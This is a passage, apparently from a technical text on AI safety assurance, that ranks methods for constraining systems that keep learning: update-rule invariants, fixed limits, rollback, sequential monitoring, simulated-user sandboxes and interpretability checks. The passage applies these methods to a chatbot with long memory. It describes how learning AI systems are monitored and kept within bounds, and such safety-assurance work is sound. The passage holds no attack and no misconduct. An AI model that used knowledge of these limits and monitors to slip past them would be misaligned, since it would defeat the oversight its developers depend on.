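Menzies and Pecheur arrange ordinary verification methods on a scale from testing, through run-time monitoring, to mathematical proof, and note that stronger methods generally require more expertise. Methods for changing systems can be ranked similarly. The table lists them from the strongest guarantee to the weakest, and also ranks them by how many kinds of system they suit, with 1 suiting the most.

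| Method | What it can guarantee | Range | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant of the update rule | A property that holds after every possible history | 6 | Equations simple enough for a proof |
| Fixed limit around the learner | The learner cannot cross one particular boundary | 5 | A measurable boundary and a safe fallback |
| Resets and rollback | A return to a state that someone has tested | 1 | A saved copy |
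| Sequential monitoring | A limit on false alarms while the system changes | 2 | Someone who can recognise failures fairly soon |
| Trajectory sandbox | A bound on bad outcomes in simulated histories | 3 | Realistic simulated users and recognisable failures |
| Checks of internal mechanisms | Nothing yet for large models | 4 | A network whose mechanisms researchers understand |

The order of the first two is debatable. An invariant can cover everything the learner does, but a fixed limit needs a much shorter proof, which is less likely to contain a mistake. Where drift bounds belong in the table depends on the model. In one as simple as the two-weight chatbot, they can be as strong as an invariant, while in a large network they are mainly useful for deciding when to test again.

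Nobody has a useful invariant of what a chatbot with a long memory learns. Fixed limits mostly cover actions such as payments and deletions, so for everything the chatbot says, its developers have to rely on the methods lower in the table.
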